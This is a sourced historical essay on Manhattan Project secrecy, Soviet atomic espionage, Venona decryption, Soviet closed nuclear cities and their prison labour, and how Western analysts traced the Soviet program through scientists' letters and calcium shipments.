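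*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) ranks "Forbidden City", a *Cleveland Press* article of March 13, 1944, first. Its writer, John Raper, heard about Los Alamos while on vacation in New Mexico. He named the town, gave its population as 5,000 to 6,000, and said Robert Oppenheimer was in charge. He also described how mechanics passed half-finished work to one another so that nobody saw the whole, and repeated local talk of tremendous explosions.

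Raper did not know what the laboratory was for and passed on guesses about poison gas, explosives and a beam that could stop aircraft engines. But a physicist would have known Oppenheimer's field, and Wellerstein argues that a spy interested in nuclear weapons would have found the combination well worth following up. Security officers at Los Alamos thought Raper had simply combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. The Office of Censorship stopped *Time* magazine from publishing a related story. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned Raper was in his sixties.

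Other leaks revealed different parts of the project.

| Date | Where it appeared | What it revealed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1943 | *Washington Post* and *Spokane Spokesman-Review* | A half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State | National Counterintelligence Center |
| Late 1943 | Several Tennessee newspapers | The Clinton Engineer Works was making a secret weapon that might end the war | National Counterintelligence Center |
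| March 1944 | *Cleveland Press* | The name, size and scientific director of Los Alamos | Wellerstein |
| April 1944 | *Oregon Journal* | A congressman's remarks about Hanford's "mystery load" and a new weapon | Northwest Power and Conservation Council |
| 1945 | *Chicago Maroon*, a student newspaper | A profile of Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory | Atomic Heritage Foundation |

The Office of Censorship got the two stories of late 1943 withdrawn before they spread far. It tried but failed to stop the *Oregon Journal*. The congressman, Homer Angell of Oregon, had defended spending on Hanford by saying it would turn large amounts of electricity into "the most important projectile yet developed."

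By the spring of 1944, a reader who had collected these items would have known roughly where all three main sites were. They would also have known that two of the sites were working on an important new weapon, that one used a great deal of electricity and that a theoretical physicist ran the third. None of the articles connected the sites to each other.

### Why Germany and Japan did not notice

Project security officers found no Axis espionage during the war. On its own, this is weak evidence that there was none, because the same officers learned of the Soviet agents at Los Alamos only in the late summer of 1945. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) points out that the project's internal history wrongly concluded in 1944 that the officers had prevented any substantial leak of information.

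The reaction of German scientists to Hiroshima is better evidence of what Germany knew. After Germany surrendered, Britain held ten of its nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, several of them, including Werner Heisenberg, at first doubted that the bomb was atomic. They would hardly have doubted it if German intelligence had told them about Oak Ridge and Hanford.

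On March 10, 1945, a Japanese balloon bomb briefly shut down all three of Hanford's reactors. Japan was releasing balloons with bombs attached, which drifted across the Pacific on the wind. One hit a power line between the Grand Coulee and Bonneville stations, and the surge tripped the reactors' safety devices. Japan had not aimed the balloon at Hanford and did not know it had stopped the reactors.

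Secrecy explains part of this failure. It kept the purpose of the sites out of print and separated facts that would have revealed more together. But an enemy with agents in Knoxville or Spokane could have started with what the local papers printed.

Germany had few such agents. The FBI had arrested 33 members of Germany's main American spy ring in 1941, before the Army took over the bomb project. Neither Germany nor Japan could regularly photograph the American interior from the air, and satellites did not exist. Photographs of Hanford would have shown huge concrete buildings miles apart in a near-desert, with pumping stations on the river. No aluminum plant needed that layout, but only someone who already suspected a plutonium plant would have recognized it as one.

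In 1942 German officials concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war. A committee of Japanese physicists working for the navy decided in 1943 that even the United States would probably not manage it. A government that believes this has little reason to send agents to look for uranium plants, and will tend to assume a mysterious factory is for something else. The United States had dozens of other secret weapons projects, as a commenter on Wellerstein's article points out, so a secret site in the desert could have had another purpose. Most American scientists had also agreed in 1940 to stop publishing sensitive work on fission, which helped sustain this disbelief.

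Disbelief probably mattered most, because it affected both what the Axis looked for and how it would have interpreted what it found. Wellerstein also attributes much of the outcome to luck. The Army's secrecy was good enough against enemies who were barely looking for a bomb, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which was looking for one and had agents inside the project.

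## Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist then serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, worked out without help from any spy that the Americans and British were probably building an atomic bomb. He noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia, a science news site, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and had classified their results. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research and build a bomb.

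Flerov knew the field well enough to notice that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, as they had agreed to do in 1940. He and a colleague had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron hitting it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He could infer from the silence that somebody was trying to build a bomb, but not how large the program was or how far it had got.

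Soviet physicists also learned a good deal from what their colleagues abroad had published before secrecy set in. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes how Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton estimated in 1941 that the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, was 10 kilograms. They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published in 1940. The same paper led Peierls and Otto Frisch to tell the British government that a bomb needed kilograms of enriched uranium, rather than the tons others had assumed. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

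### The British report of 1941

The British government asked six physicists, known as the MAUD committee, to check Frisch and Peierls's claims. In July 1941 the committee reported that 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. President Roosevelt heard about the findings in October. A Soviet agent in London sent the report to Moscow the same month.

Moscow did not act on the British report at first. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap because his British sources were supplying such good material. Stalin approved a small research project only in September 1942, after separate information about German work arrived. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the project, first saw the British report that autumn, about a year after it reached Moscow. He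 told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

It is still unclear who leaked the report. Holloway names John Cairncross, who, according to the journalist Pruitt, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a senior official involved with the British project. But a footnote in documents prepared by the KGB, the Soviet security service, names Donald Maclean, a British diplomat with the codename "Leaf". A 1994 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books includes a written denial by Cairncross. He admitted giving Moscow decoded German messages, but said the atomic charge rested only on his name appearing on the cover of a committee's minutes. Neither his denial nor the KGB footnote is strong evidence, because Cairncross had reason to deny the charge and the KGB sometimes published false information about its agents.

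At first, Moscow learned much less about the American program. In the same exchange, the journalist Thomas Powers writes that the first intelligence material from the United States reached Soviet scientists around July 1943 and seems to have been mostly titles and summaries of laboratory reports. In March 1943, three months after Enrico Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction in Chicago, the Soviet scientists closest to the intelligence service thought Fermi was still in New York. In December 1944 Kurchatov still did not know that Los Alamos existed, although a Soviet agent was already working there and the *Cleveland Press* had named the laboratory and its director that March.

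### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project and, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1942. He went to the United States with a British team in 1943 and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. There he worked on the theory of implosion for the plutonium bomb, a job that required detailed knowledge of the weapon.

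Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

Fuchs also told the Soviets that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb. Some of the plutonium made in a reactor fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Plutonium therefore needs implosion, which is much faster. Los Alamos discovered the problem only after the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had produced plutonium to study. Soviet scientists had no samples, so they could not have measured the effect themselves, but Fuchs could explain it in a few sentences.

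After the war Fuchs returned to Britain and headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. In his statement of January 27, 1950, reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he called giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb "the worst I have done." He said he last handed over information in February or March 1949.

Fuchs's confession was incomplete. He told the FBI that he had not passed on radiation implosion, an idea that later became central to the hydrogen bomb, but Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes Russian evidence that he had. The early American design he described was wrong, so it did not give Soviet scientists a working hydrogen bomb, though they kept trying to make a version of it work until early 1954.

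### Hall, Greenglass and Seborer

At least three other people spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, including Theodore Hall, a young physicist working on the plutonium bomb, and David Greenglass, an Army technician. Greenglass's sister, Ethel, was married to Julius Rosenberg, who headed a group of Soviet agents. Harry Gold, a courier, carried material from both Fuchs and Greenglass.

*Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017) reports that Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass between them passed on the method for extracting bomb-grade uranium, plans for production plants, and the engineering principles of implosion. Their contributions are hard to separate, but Greenglass was a technician and would have understood much less of the physics than the other two.

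The evidence about the fourth spy is thinner. Klehr and Haynes (2019) identify him in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* as Oscar Seborer, an Army engineer who worked at Oak Ridge and then, from 1944 to 1946, at Los Alamos. In 1955 a lawyer with Soviet contacts told an FBI informant about him. The lawyer wrote a note saying that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb," then burned the note. This account is secondhand, and "the formula" is too vague to show what Seborer passed on. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer* still ranks Fuchs as by far the most damaging of the laboratory's wartime spies.

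### George Koval at Oak Ridge and Dayton

George Koval worked for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He was born in Iowa in 1913, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932, and studied chemistry in Moscow. The GRU sent him back to the United States in 1940 to find out about chemical and biological weapons. The US Army drafted him in 1943, gave him scientific training, and sent him to Oak Ridge in August 1944, according to a review published by the CIA (2021) of Ann Hagedorn's biography of him.

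Koval worked at Oak Ridge as a health physicist, monitoring workers' exposure to radiation. He had to visit many parts of the site, unlike a calutron operator, who worked at a control panel. He had a top-secret clearance and an Army jeep. In June 1945 the Army transferred him to Dayton, Ohio, where the chemical company Monsanto produced polonium for the plutonium bomb's initiator, the part that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction at the right moment.

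Hagedorn, citing GRU documents, says Koval gave Moscow the layouts of plants at both places and methods for producing plutonium and polonium. How he got to Oak Ridge is less certain. Some writers think the GRU arranged it, while Hagedorn thinks the Army put a trained man in a suitable job. The historian Robert Norris, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, calls the posting "just a lucky hit for the GRU."

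Koval's importance is also uncertain. When President Putin honored him in 2007, Russia said his work had considerably sped up the Soviet bomb, according to The Dayton Jewish Observer's *The Soviet spy who stole atomic secrets in Dayton*. But the GRU had an interest in making him look good. In 1999 Koval, retired and short of money, had asked the US embassy in Moscow whether he qualified for veteran's benefits. The GRU, probably fearing bad publicity, raised his pension and wrote an official history of his case.

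### Why fences and compartments did not stop them

These men had passes to the fenced sites. The Army needed scientists and technicians quickly and did little to check their backgrounds. Koval told the Army that his parents were dead, though they were living in the Soviet Far East, and he listed false jobs to cover his eight years in the Soviet Union. A serious check would probably have exposed him. British officials had chosen Fuchs for their team.

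Compartmentalization limited what most workers could give away, but some essential jobs required wider access. Theorists had to understand how the parts of the bomb worked together, and health physicists had to go wherever there was radiation.

The stolen information was also easy to carry. Fuchs could remember much of it, and the rest could be photographed. In one telegram, the KGB's New York office reported that it was sending 56 rolls of film to Moscow by courier, all from a single agent who worked outside the atomic project. By contrast, the Oak Ridge plants took more than a year to produce the uranium for one bomb, and stealing it would have left an obvious gap in the stock.

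The Army's security officers worked hard to catch spies. One posed as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to Aftergood's description of the Manhattan District's internal history. The officers wrongly believed that no substantial information had leaked because they judged by the cases they had detected, which did not include Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass or Koval.

### What the Soviet telegrams revealed

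The Army had already started the work that would show how wrong this was. In February 1943 its codebreakers at Arlington Hall, Virginia, began studying Soviet diplomatic telegrams in a program later called Venona. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), a history by the US agency that inherited the program, explains how the codebreakers read some of the telegrams.

A Soviet clerk first used a codebook to turn words into groups of digits. The clerk then added random digits from a page of a "one-time pad"; the recipient had a copy of the page and subtracted them. Nobody can break this system if the clerks use every page only once. But the Soviet center that made the pads had duplicated some pages. If m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are two coded messages, and the same random digits k hide both, the telegrams are

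c<sub>1</sub> = m<sub>1</sub> + k and c<sub>2</sub> = m<sub>2</sub> + k, so c<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>2</sub> = m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>2</sub>.

The random digits cancel out. The result still isn't readable, but it depends only on the codebook, and codebreakers can attack it by looking for common words and phrases.

How much the codebreakers could read depended on how many pages the center had duplicated. They could read at least part of 49 percent of the KGB's telegrams from New York to Moscow in 1944, but only 15 percent in 1943 and 1.8 percent in 1942. In December 1946 the codebreaker Meredith Gardner found a list of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists in a two-year-old telegram. The program eventually translated roughly 3,000 messages, and its first public release contained 49 associated with atomic espionage. One of these, from April 1945, described Fuchs's information as "of great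 value" and said that his latest report contained the first information from New York about electromagnetic separation, the method used at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant.

Investigators identified Fuchs in the summer of 1949 by comparing details in the telegrams with his career. One telegram reported that the agent had flown to Chicago in late 1944, and Fuchs had made an official trip there. The government could not produce the telegrams in court without revealing that it could read them. According to The National Archives, investigators found no other evidence of his spying, so his conviction depended entirely on his confession. Fuchs then identified Gold from photographs, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass.

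| Spy | When investigators identified him | When the public learned of him | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klaus Fuchs | Summer 1949 | 1950 | NSA; Klehr and Haynes |
| David Greenglass | June 1950 | 1950 | Klehr and Haynes |
| Theodore Hall | Between 1948 and 1951 | 1995 | NSA; Klehr and Haynes |
| Oscar Seborer | 1955 | 2019 | Klehr and Haynes |
| George Koval | 1954 or later | 2007 | CIA; Smithsonian Magazine |

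All five had left the Manhattan Project years before investigators identified them.

The telegrams are good evidence that someone was spying, but weaker evidence of what that person passed on, because the KGB sent documents by courier. Codenames could also be matched to the wrong person. A footnote to one translation identified "Bumble-bee" as Greenglass until someone corrected it by hand to Walter Lippmann, a newspaper columnist. Other codenames connected with the atomic project remain unidentified, so there may have been more spies.

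Historians reject some of the most famous accusations. In the 1994 book *Special Tasks*, Pavel Sudoplatov, a retired Soviet intelligence officer, names Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr as sources. Powers argues that this is very unlikely because Kurchatov did not know about Fermi's reactor or Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer, Fermi or Szilard could each have told Moscow about at least one of them. Bohr did meet a Soviet physicist in November 1945, but he told Western intelligence officers beforehand and disclosed only what the American government had already published. Klehr and Haynes also dismiss "Perseus," a supposed spy at Los Alamos whom KGB officers described in memoirs. They think Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive.

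### How much time the spies saved

The usual estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet atomic program a year or two, the figure Burr (2009) gives in a briefing for the National Security Archive. Holloway's estimate, as reported by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), is "months or even years." Kurchatov wrote that espionage let his scientists bypass many labor-intensive phases of the work. Haynes and Klehr argue that it gave the Soviet Union a bomb several years sooner and much more cheaply.

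American forecasts give some support to the higher estimate. In 1948 and 1949, American intelligence analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, without knowing how many spies there had been. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, about four years earlier. At a hearing that October, Senator Edwin Johnson doubted that the Soviets had found the best method without help. But the analysts also knew little about Soviet plants, so espionage may not explain the whole error.

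The American timetable suggests a smaller saving. Los Alamos learned in the summer of 1944 that reactor-made plutonium would need implosion, and it tested an implosion bomb about a year later, in July 1945. If Soviet physicists had needed twice as long to develop their own design, the stolen one would have saved them about two years of design work. They were very capable, as their 1941 calculation shows, and they later developed a workable hydrogen bomb that owed little to American designs.

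Even this may overstate how much sooner the bomb was ready, because the Soviets needed plutonium as well as a design. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947. According to Holloway, he missed that date partly because his first production reactor ran into trouble and had to close for a year. His designers could have used that time to work on their own design. But the spies also supplied information about making plutonium, which may have brought the whole schedule forward.

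Secrecy inside the Soviet program also reduced the benefit of the espionage. Kurchatov could share the stolen material with only a few colleagues. He kept some of it in his desk and passed on results without saying where they came from. Many of his scientists thought that another Soviet group had done the work or that he had remarkable intuition.

This evidence suggests that espionage saved the Soviet program one or two years rather than several. It could have saved several only if Soviet physicists would otherwise have needed far longer than the Americans to develop a design, and if plutonium production would not have held them up anyway.

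### What the spies could not supply

Stalin had years of reports about the bomb before he made it a priority. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash program.

The program's first problem was getting enough uranium, and in August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would find it. They had some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and access to a mine in Czechoslovakia that could not produce much. Earlier that year Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin had gone to Germany and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. By Khariton's account, Kurchatov thought this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying is also a year. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in eastern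 Germany, which became a major source of ore.

Stolen plans also could not replace industrial experience. The Soviet Union pursued uranium enrichment at the same time as plutonium, and Fuchs had told it about one of the methods used at Oak Ridge, but it had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. According to Holloway, if it had been able to make some earlier, its first bomb would have been a gun-type uranium weapon, which did not require the stolen implosion design.

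By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the Soviet program in some way. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting for it or mining it in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made material for the bombs.

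## Soviet closed cities, and what letters and freight records revealed

From 1946 the Soviet government built ten closed cities for its most important nuclear plants and laboratories and left them off maps. It could try to hide even their locations because it controlled the press and the courts. In the United States, anyone who read the local papers in Tennessee or Washington State could find out roughly where Oak Ridge and Hanford were.

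Western attempts to place agents inside the program mostly failed. American and British intelligence officers instead read the mail of German scientists working in the Soviet Union, questioned defectors, and followed freight from a chemical plant in East Germany. By the summer of 1947 they had good evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to make plutonium for a bomb, but they expected the first bomb about four years later than it came.

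### Ten cities missing from the map

Bukharin explains in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that the builders chose dense forest deep inside the country to keep spies away and make the plants harder to bomb. In unclassified documents, each city's name was that of a nearby town plus a number. The CIA used its own names for the cities, usually those of neighboring towns or villages.

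| City today | Soviet name | CIA's name | Founded | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | Sarova | 1946 | Weapons design and assembly |
| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | Verkh-Neyvinsk | 1946 | Enriched uranium |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-40, later -65 | Kyshtym | 1947 | Plutonium (the Mayak complex) |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | Nizhnaya Tura | 1947 | Enriched uranium, later weapons assembly |
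| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | Tomsk | 1949 | Plutonium and enriched uranium |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | Dodonovo | 1950 | Plutonium |
| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | Yuryuzan | 1952 | Weapons assembly |
| Zarechny | Penza-19 | Penza | 1955 | Weapons assembly |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zaozerniy | 1956 | Enriched uranium |
| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | Kasli | 1957 | Weapons design |

Sarov's restricted area covered 232 square kilometers, almost the same as Oak Ridge. A double fence surrounded it, and more fences and armed guards protected each laboratory and test area inside. In a zone outside the fence, residents needed permits, visitors could not stay overnight, and outsiders could not pick mushrooms. The government also banned flights over the plants. The first aircraft to pass over Mayak in almost 15 years was the American U-2 spy plane that Soviet missiles shot down soon afterward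 near Sverdlovsk.

The plants communicated with Moscow mainly by landline and microwave link, which were harder for American listening stations to intercept than short-wave radio. Couriers carried the most sensitive production figures.

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, Soviet officials kept even the word "uranium" secret, calling it strontium, lead, tar, phosphorus, bismuth, A-9 or BR-10, among other names. One name for highly enriched uranium was "moist kremnil." The names differed between plants and changed from time to time, so a spy with papers from two plants might not have realized that both sets were about the same material.

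Inside the plants, compartmentalization went further than at Oak Ridge. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the workshop at Mayak that purified plutonium, recalled that his staff put plutonium paste in a box and sent it on without knowing how much was in it. Even after he became the plant's chief engineer, only the director of the complex knew the production plan, and the planning documents existed in single copies. Gladyshev thought that the secrecy "bordered on insanity" and that it sometimes put workers in danger.

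### Moving Mayak to hide its steam

The planners first intended to build Mayak near the Ufa River. In November 1945 Kurchatov asked Beria, who now ran the program for Stalin, to move the site. Kurchatov explained that the reactor's cooling towers would contain water at about 80 °C and produce large amounts of steam, especially in winter, which would reveal the plant. He proposed Lake Kyzyltash, which could supply enough cold water to make the towers unnecessary.

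The main argument against the lake site was that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake. Kurchatov found this unconvincing because that part of the Urals has many lakes of similar shape, but Beria's committee moved the plant.

The reactor still had to get rid of its heat, so the move only changed how that heat could be detected. Pumps drew water from the lake, passed it directly through the reactor and returned it hot. Cochran and Norris report in *A First Look at the Soviet Bomb Complex* that a satellite image from before 1989 showed a plume of hot water in the lake. Images from 1989 also showed two warm streams entering the Yenisei River at Zheleznogorsk, where the reactors were deep inside a mountain. Kurchatov could not have planned for satellites in 1945, and a plume in a lake was much harder to see from an aircraft than a column of steam.

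The secrecy harmed people near Mayak. The plant that extracted the plutonium poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, and officials did not tell the villagers downstream, who drank the water and gave it to their animals. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, cites official reports that the pollution affected some 124,000 people. The government resettled about 8,000 of them, but only in 1955.

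### Builders who could not go home

The Soviet program relied heavily on prisoners and soldiers, who, unlike construction workers at Oak Ridge, could not quit and go where they liked. At least 15 of the country's 114 labor camps supplied workers to build nuclear sites. In 1950 these camps held about 100,000 people, nearly 4 percent of all prisoners in the system. More than 20,000 prisoners were working at Mayak in late 1947 and about 10,000 at Sarov. Verkh-Neyvinsk had over 18,000 in 1950 and 1951.

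Prisoners who built the plants could reveal their locations once released, so the security service's policy was to choose people with sentences of at least five years and at least three years left to serve. When construction ended, it moved them to the remote camps at Vorkuta for the rest of their terms, then released them in the far north or in Central Asia. According to a journalist whom Bukharin quotes, word spread through the camps that a nuclear assignment amounted to a death sentence.

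An amnesty in 1948 upset this arrangement by freeing 2,292 prisoners at Sarov. Officials expected most of them to stay on as civilian workers, but many openly refused. That December, the interior ministry ordered 2,000 freed prisoners moved from Sarov to a camp in the Magadan region, in the far northeast.

The soldiers were only slightly better off. Many had been prisoners of war in Germany, which made the government distrust them. At the end of their service they had to sign a promise to say nothing for 25 years, and the security service had orders to keep them on as civilians at other secret sites. Ships took some of them to Magadan as well, along with their wives and children. More than 5,000 people from the atomic sites arrived there in the autumn of 1949. Officials sent them to isolated mines and kept people from different sites apart so nobody could put together a list of the plants.

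Such a large movement of people attracted attention. Medvedev writes that Western intelligence services learned that atomic workers were arriving in Magadan and wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union planned to build an atomic power station there.

Permanent employees had better housing and pay but lived under similar restrictions. They promised not to name the city or any town, river or lake near it. Censors read their mail, and at first employees could leave only on business or for emergencies. In the 1950s, workers who agreed to spend their vacations inside the fence received a bonus of half a month's salary. In 1957, all residents finally received passes that let them leave for a day whenever they wanted.

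### How many people worked on the Soviet program

Estimates of the number of prisoners at Mayak alone vary by a factor of three or more. Medvedev, using a reference work on the camps, gives 20,376 prisoners at the end of 1947 and 45,000 builders, including soldiers, in 1948. Cochran and Norris repeat a report that 70,000 inmates from 12 camps built the complex. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, also by Medvedev, quotes a document released by the CIA, which gives figures of about 60,000 convicts and 25,000 captured soldiers there in 1956. The camp figures are probably the most reliable for the 1940s, because they are exact and dated. The 70,000 figure may include everyone who passed through.

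In the same newspaper article, Medvedev argues that the whole program used "millions" of prisoners. He bases this on how much there was to build, and the camp figures do not support it. If the 15 camps held 100,000 prisoners throughout ten years of construction, and each prisoner stayed for three years, the total would be

100,000 × 10/3 ≈ 330,000.

Deaths and early transfers would raise this number, and so would including the uranium mines, which had their own camps. But the total would reach the millions only if most prisoners had been replaced every few months.

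The best overall figure is still Holloway's count of more than 600,000 people in 1951, nearly five times the American peak of about 125,000. Wellerstein has seen similar estimates and notes that they are close to the American total of about half a million, but the American total includes everyone hired during the war, while Holloway's figure covers people working at one time.

Mining explains much of the difference. About 300,000 of the 600,000 were mining uranium or looking for it. The United States bought much of its ore from the Belgian Congo and Canada and did not count the miners. Without the miners and prospectors, the Soviet workforce was about two and a half times the American peak. Nobody has a reliable count of everyone who worked on the Soviet program over the years, but the total must have been more than 600,000, because prisoners died, soldiers finished their service and builders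 moved on.

### Letters from German scientists

At the end of the war, Soviet officials recruited well over a hundred German technicians to do atomic work under a few leading scientists. Some volunteered and others had little choice. Lowenhaupt describes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* how American and British intelligence officers tracked them. He had worked in the Manhattan District's foreign intelligence section, which became part of the new American intelligence service in 1947.

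The Germans were a security problem because they would one day go home. Soviet officials kept them away from weapons work and planned to give them a few years of unclassified work before releasing them, but allowed them to write to their families. The US Army intercepted most of the letters, and British analysts compared them.

Censors removed anything obviously useful from the letters, and nearly every letter had the same return address, Post Box 1037P, Moscow. But in October 1946, a letter arrived with a postmark from Elektrostal, a town about 40 miles east of Moscow. It was from Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for Germany's wartime project.

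Adolf Krebs, another German scientist, soon confirmed that the town was important. Soviet officials had flown him to Moscow for a job interview without his consent. When he turned the job down, they let him return to East Germany, and he fled to the West. Krebs reported that Riehl's group was producing uranium metal in quantity at Elektrostal, and that other Germans were studying isotope separation at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. After four scientists defected following such interviews, Soviet officials stopped telling East Germans anything about the groups.

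Two Soviet defectors later provided more information. The first, codenamed "Gong," defected in 1949. He had worked on porous metal membranes for gaseous diffusion, a problem for which the government had offered a 100,000-ruble prize. His former professor had published papers on the same method of making porous metal but described the product as a catalyst, although its pores were about the right size for separating uranium.

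The other defector, "Icarus," was a colonel who had handled supplies for the atomic program and for Wismut, the Soviet uranium company in East Germany. (*Wismut* is German for bismuth, a code name for uranium.) In 1950 he gave analysts the correct spelling of Sidenko, the name of a lieutenant colonel who had handled the German scientists' mail in Berlin until 1946. They had known the name only from an intercepted letter. With the right spelling, they found a Sidenko who had joined the Soviet trade mission in New York that December. His group had bought about $3 million worth of goods that seemed to be for the atomic program, including machinery for extracting radium from uranium waste.

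### Finding a laboratory from the weather and a train journey

Hans Born's group, which studied the biological effects of radiation, left Elektrostal in 1948, and nobody in the West knew where it had gone. The censors let its members write about the weather, perhaps because the subject seemed harmless, and they wrote about it often in their letters.

British analysts took the weather described for a particular day and used that day's charts to mark every part of the Soviet Union that had had such weather. After about a dozen maps, only one area matched every time, a stretch of the Urals extending 100 to 200 miles north and south of Sverdlovsk.

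A man named Rintelen also wrote home about his journey from Sukhumi to join the group. On December 10 he spent the day in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow, and left that evening. He reached "the next large town" on December 12 and stayed overnight. The next evening he traveled five more hours by train, and on December 14 he finished the journey with a two-hour bus ride.

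The large town was probably Perm or Sverdlovsk. The analysts checked the timetables and ruled out Perm, because a traveler could have caught a train from there to the northern Urals the same day. From Sverdlovsk, he would have had to wait overnight only for an early-afternoon train. Some of these went to Kamyshlov, which was too far east of the mountains to match the scenery in the letters. Another left for the south at 2:20 and reached Kyshtym five hours later.

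Rintelen had written that he left in the evening, which did not fit well, but the analysts decided that a journey from 2:30 to 7:30 in a northern December would feel like an evening one. They concluded in 1951 that the group was within about 20 miles of Kyshtym. The reactor that had produced the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb was indeed in that area.

*CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) describes what a group of Germans said after they returned to Germany in 1955. They had worked at Sungul, about 20 miles from Mayak, on radioactive waste that arrived in steel cans, some of them leaking. They thought the waste came from a place called Teche. Lowenhaupt's office had a village of that name on file because it had disappeared from the official Soviet list of administrative centers in 1950. The omission was a clue, like the American silence on fission that Flerov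 had noticed.

Analysts located a reactor laboratory at Obninsk in much the same way, from mentions of a train time, a bus ride to a market town and a river good for swimming. The letters were much less useful for judging progress, because the Germans did not work on weapons and often knew little about the plants that would use their results.

### Thirty tons of calcium a month

Freight gave better evidence of the program's scale. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the large Bitterfeld plant in East Germany told American officers in Berlin that the plant had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January other sources had confirmed this and said that the Soviet order was for 30 tons a month. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes how the Manhattan District's intelligence section worked out what the metal was for.

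Calcium can pull the oxygen or fluorine out of a uranium compound and leave uranium metal, the fuel for a plutonium-producing reactor. Freeing one uranium atom, which has a mass of about 238 units, takes two calcium atoms with a combined mass of 80. In theory, 30 tons of calcium could therefore yield

30 × 238/80 ≈ 89 tons of uranium.

A real plant needs extra calcium and loses some metal, so the analysts estimated output at about 60 tons of uranium a month. At that rate, making the 150 tons that went into the first reactor at Mayak would take two and a half months.

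The analysts then looked for an innocent explanation. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons of calcium a month for radio tubes, and some 20 tons of calcium alloys for railroad bearings. The German armed forces had also used a calcium compound to inflate balloons. None of these uses required calcium purified by distillation. In the United States, all non-atomic uses took 3 to 5 tons a year, while the Soviet order came to 360.

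Purity was the strongest evidence. The Soviet order allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium, which absorb neutrons so readily that tiny amounts in the fuel can stop a chain reaction. In 1947 an American laboratory tested samples from Bitterfeld and found them good enough for the American program.

The analysts still had to find out where the calcium was going. Sources named half a dozen cities, including Leningrad and Kiev. Then an agent with access to the firm's records produced a shipping document showing that three railroad cars of calcium had left Bitterfeld for Post Box 3, Elektrostal, on July 26, 1947. Riehl was already there, and British intelligence had learned that a ten-ton car of uranium ore from Czechoslovakia went to the same town every ten days. These facts showed that Elektrostal had a factory making uranium metal, and that the Soviet Union was at least trying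 to build a large reactor.

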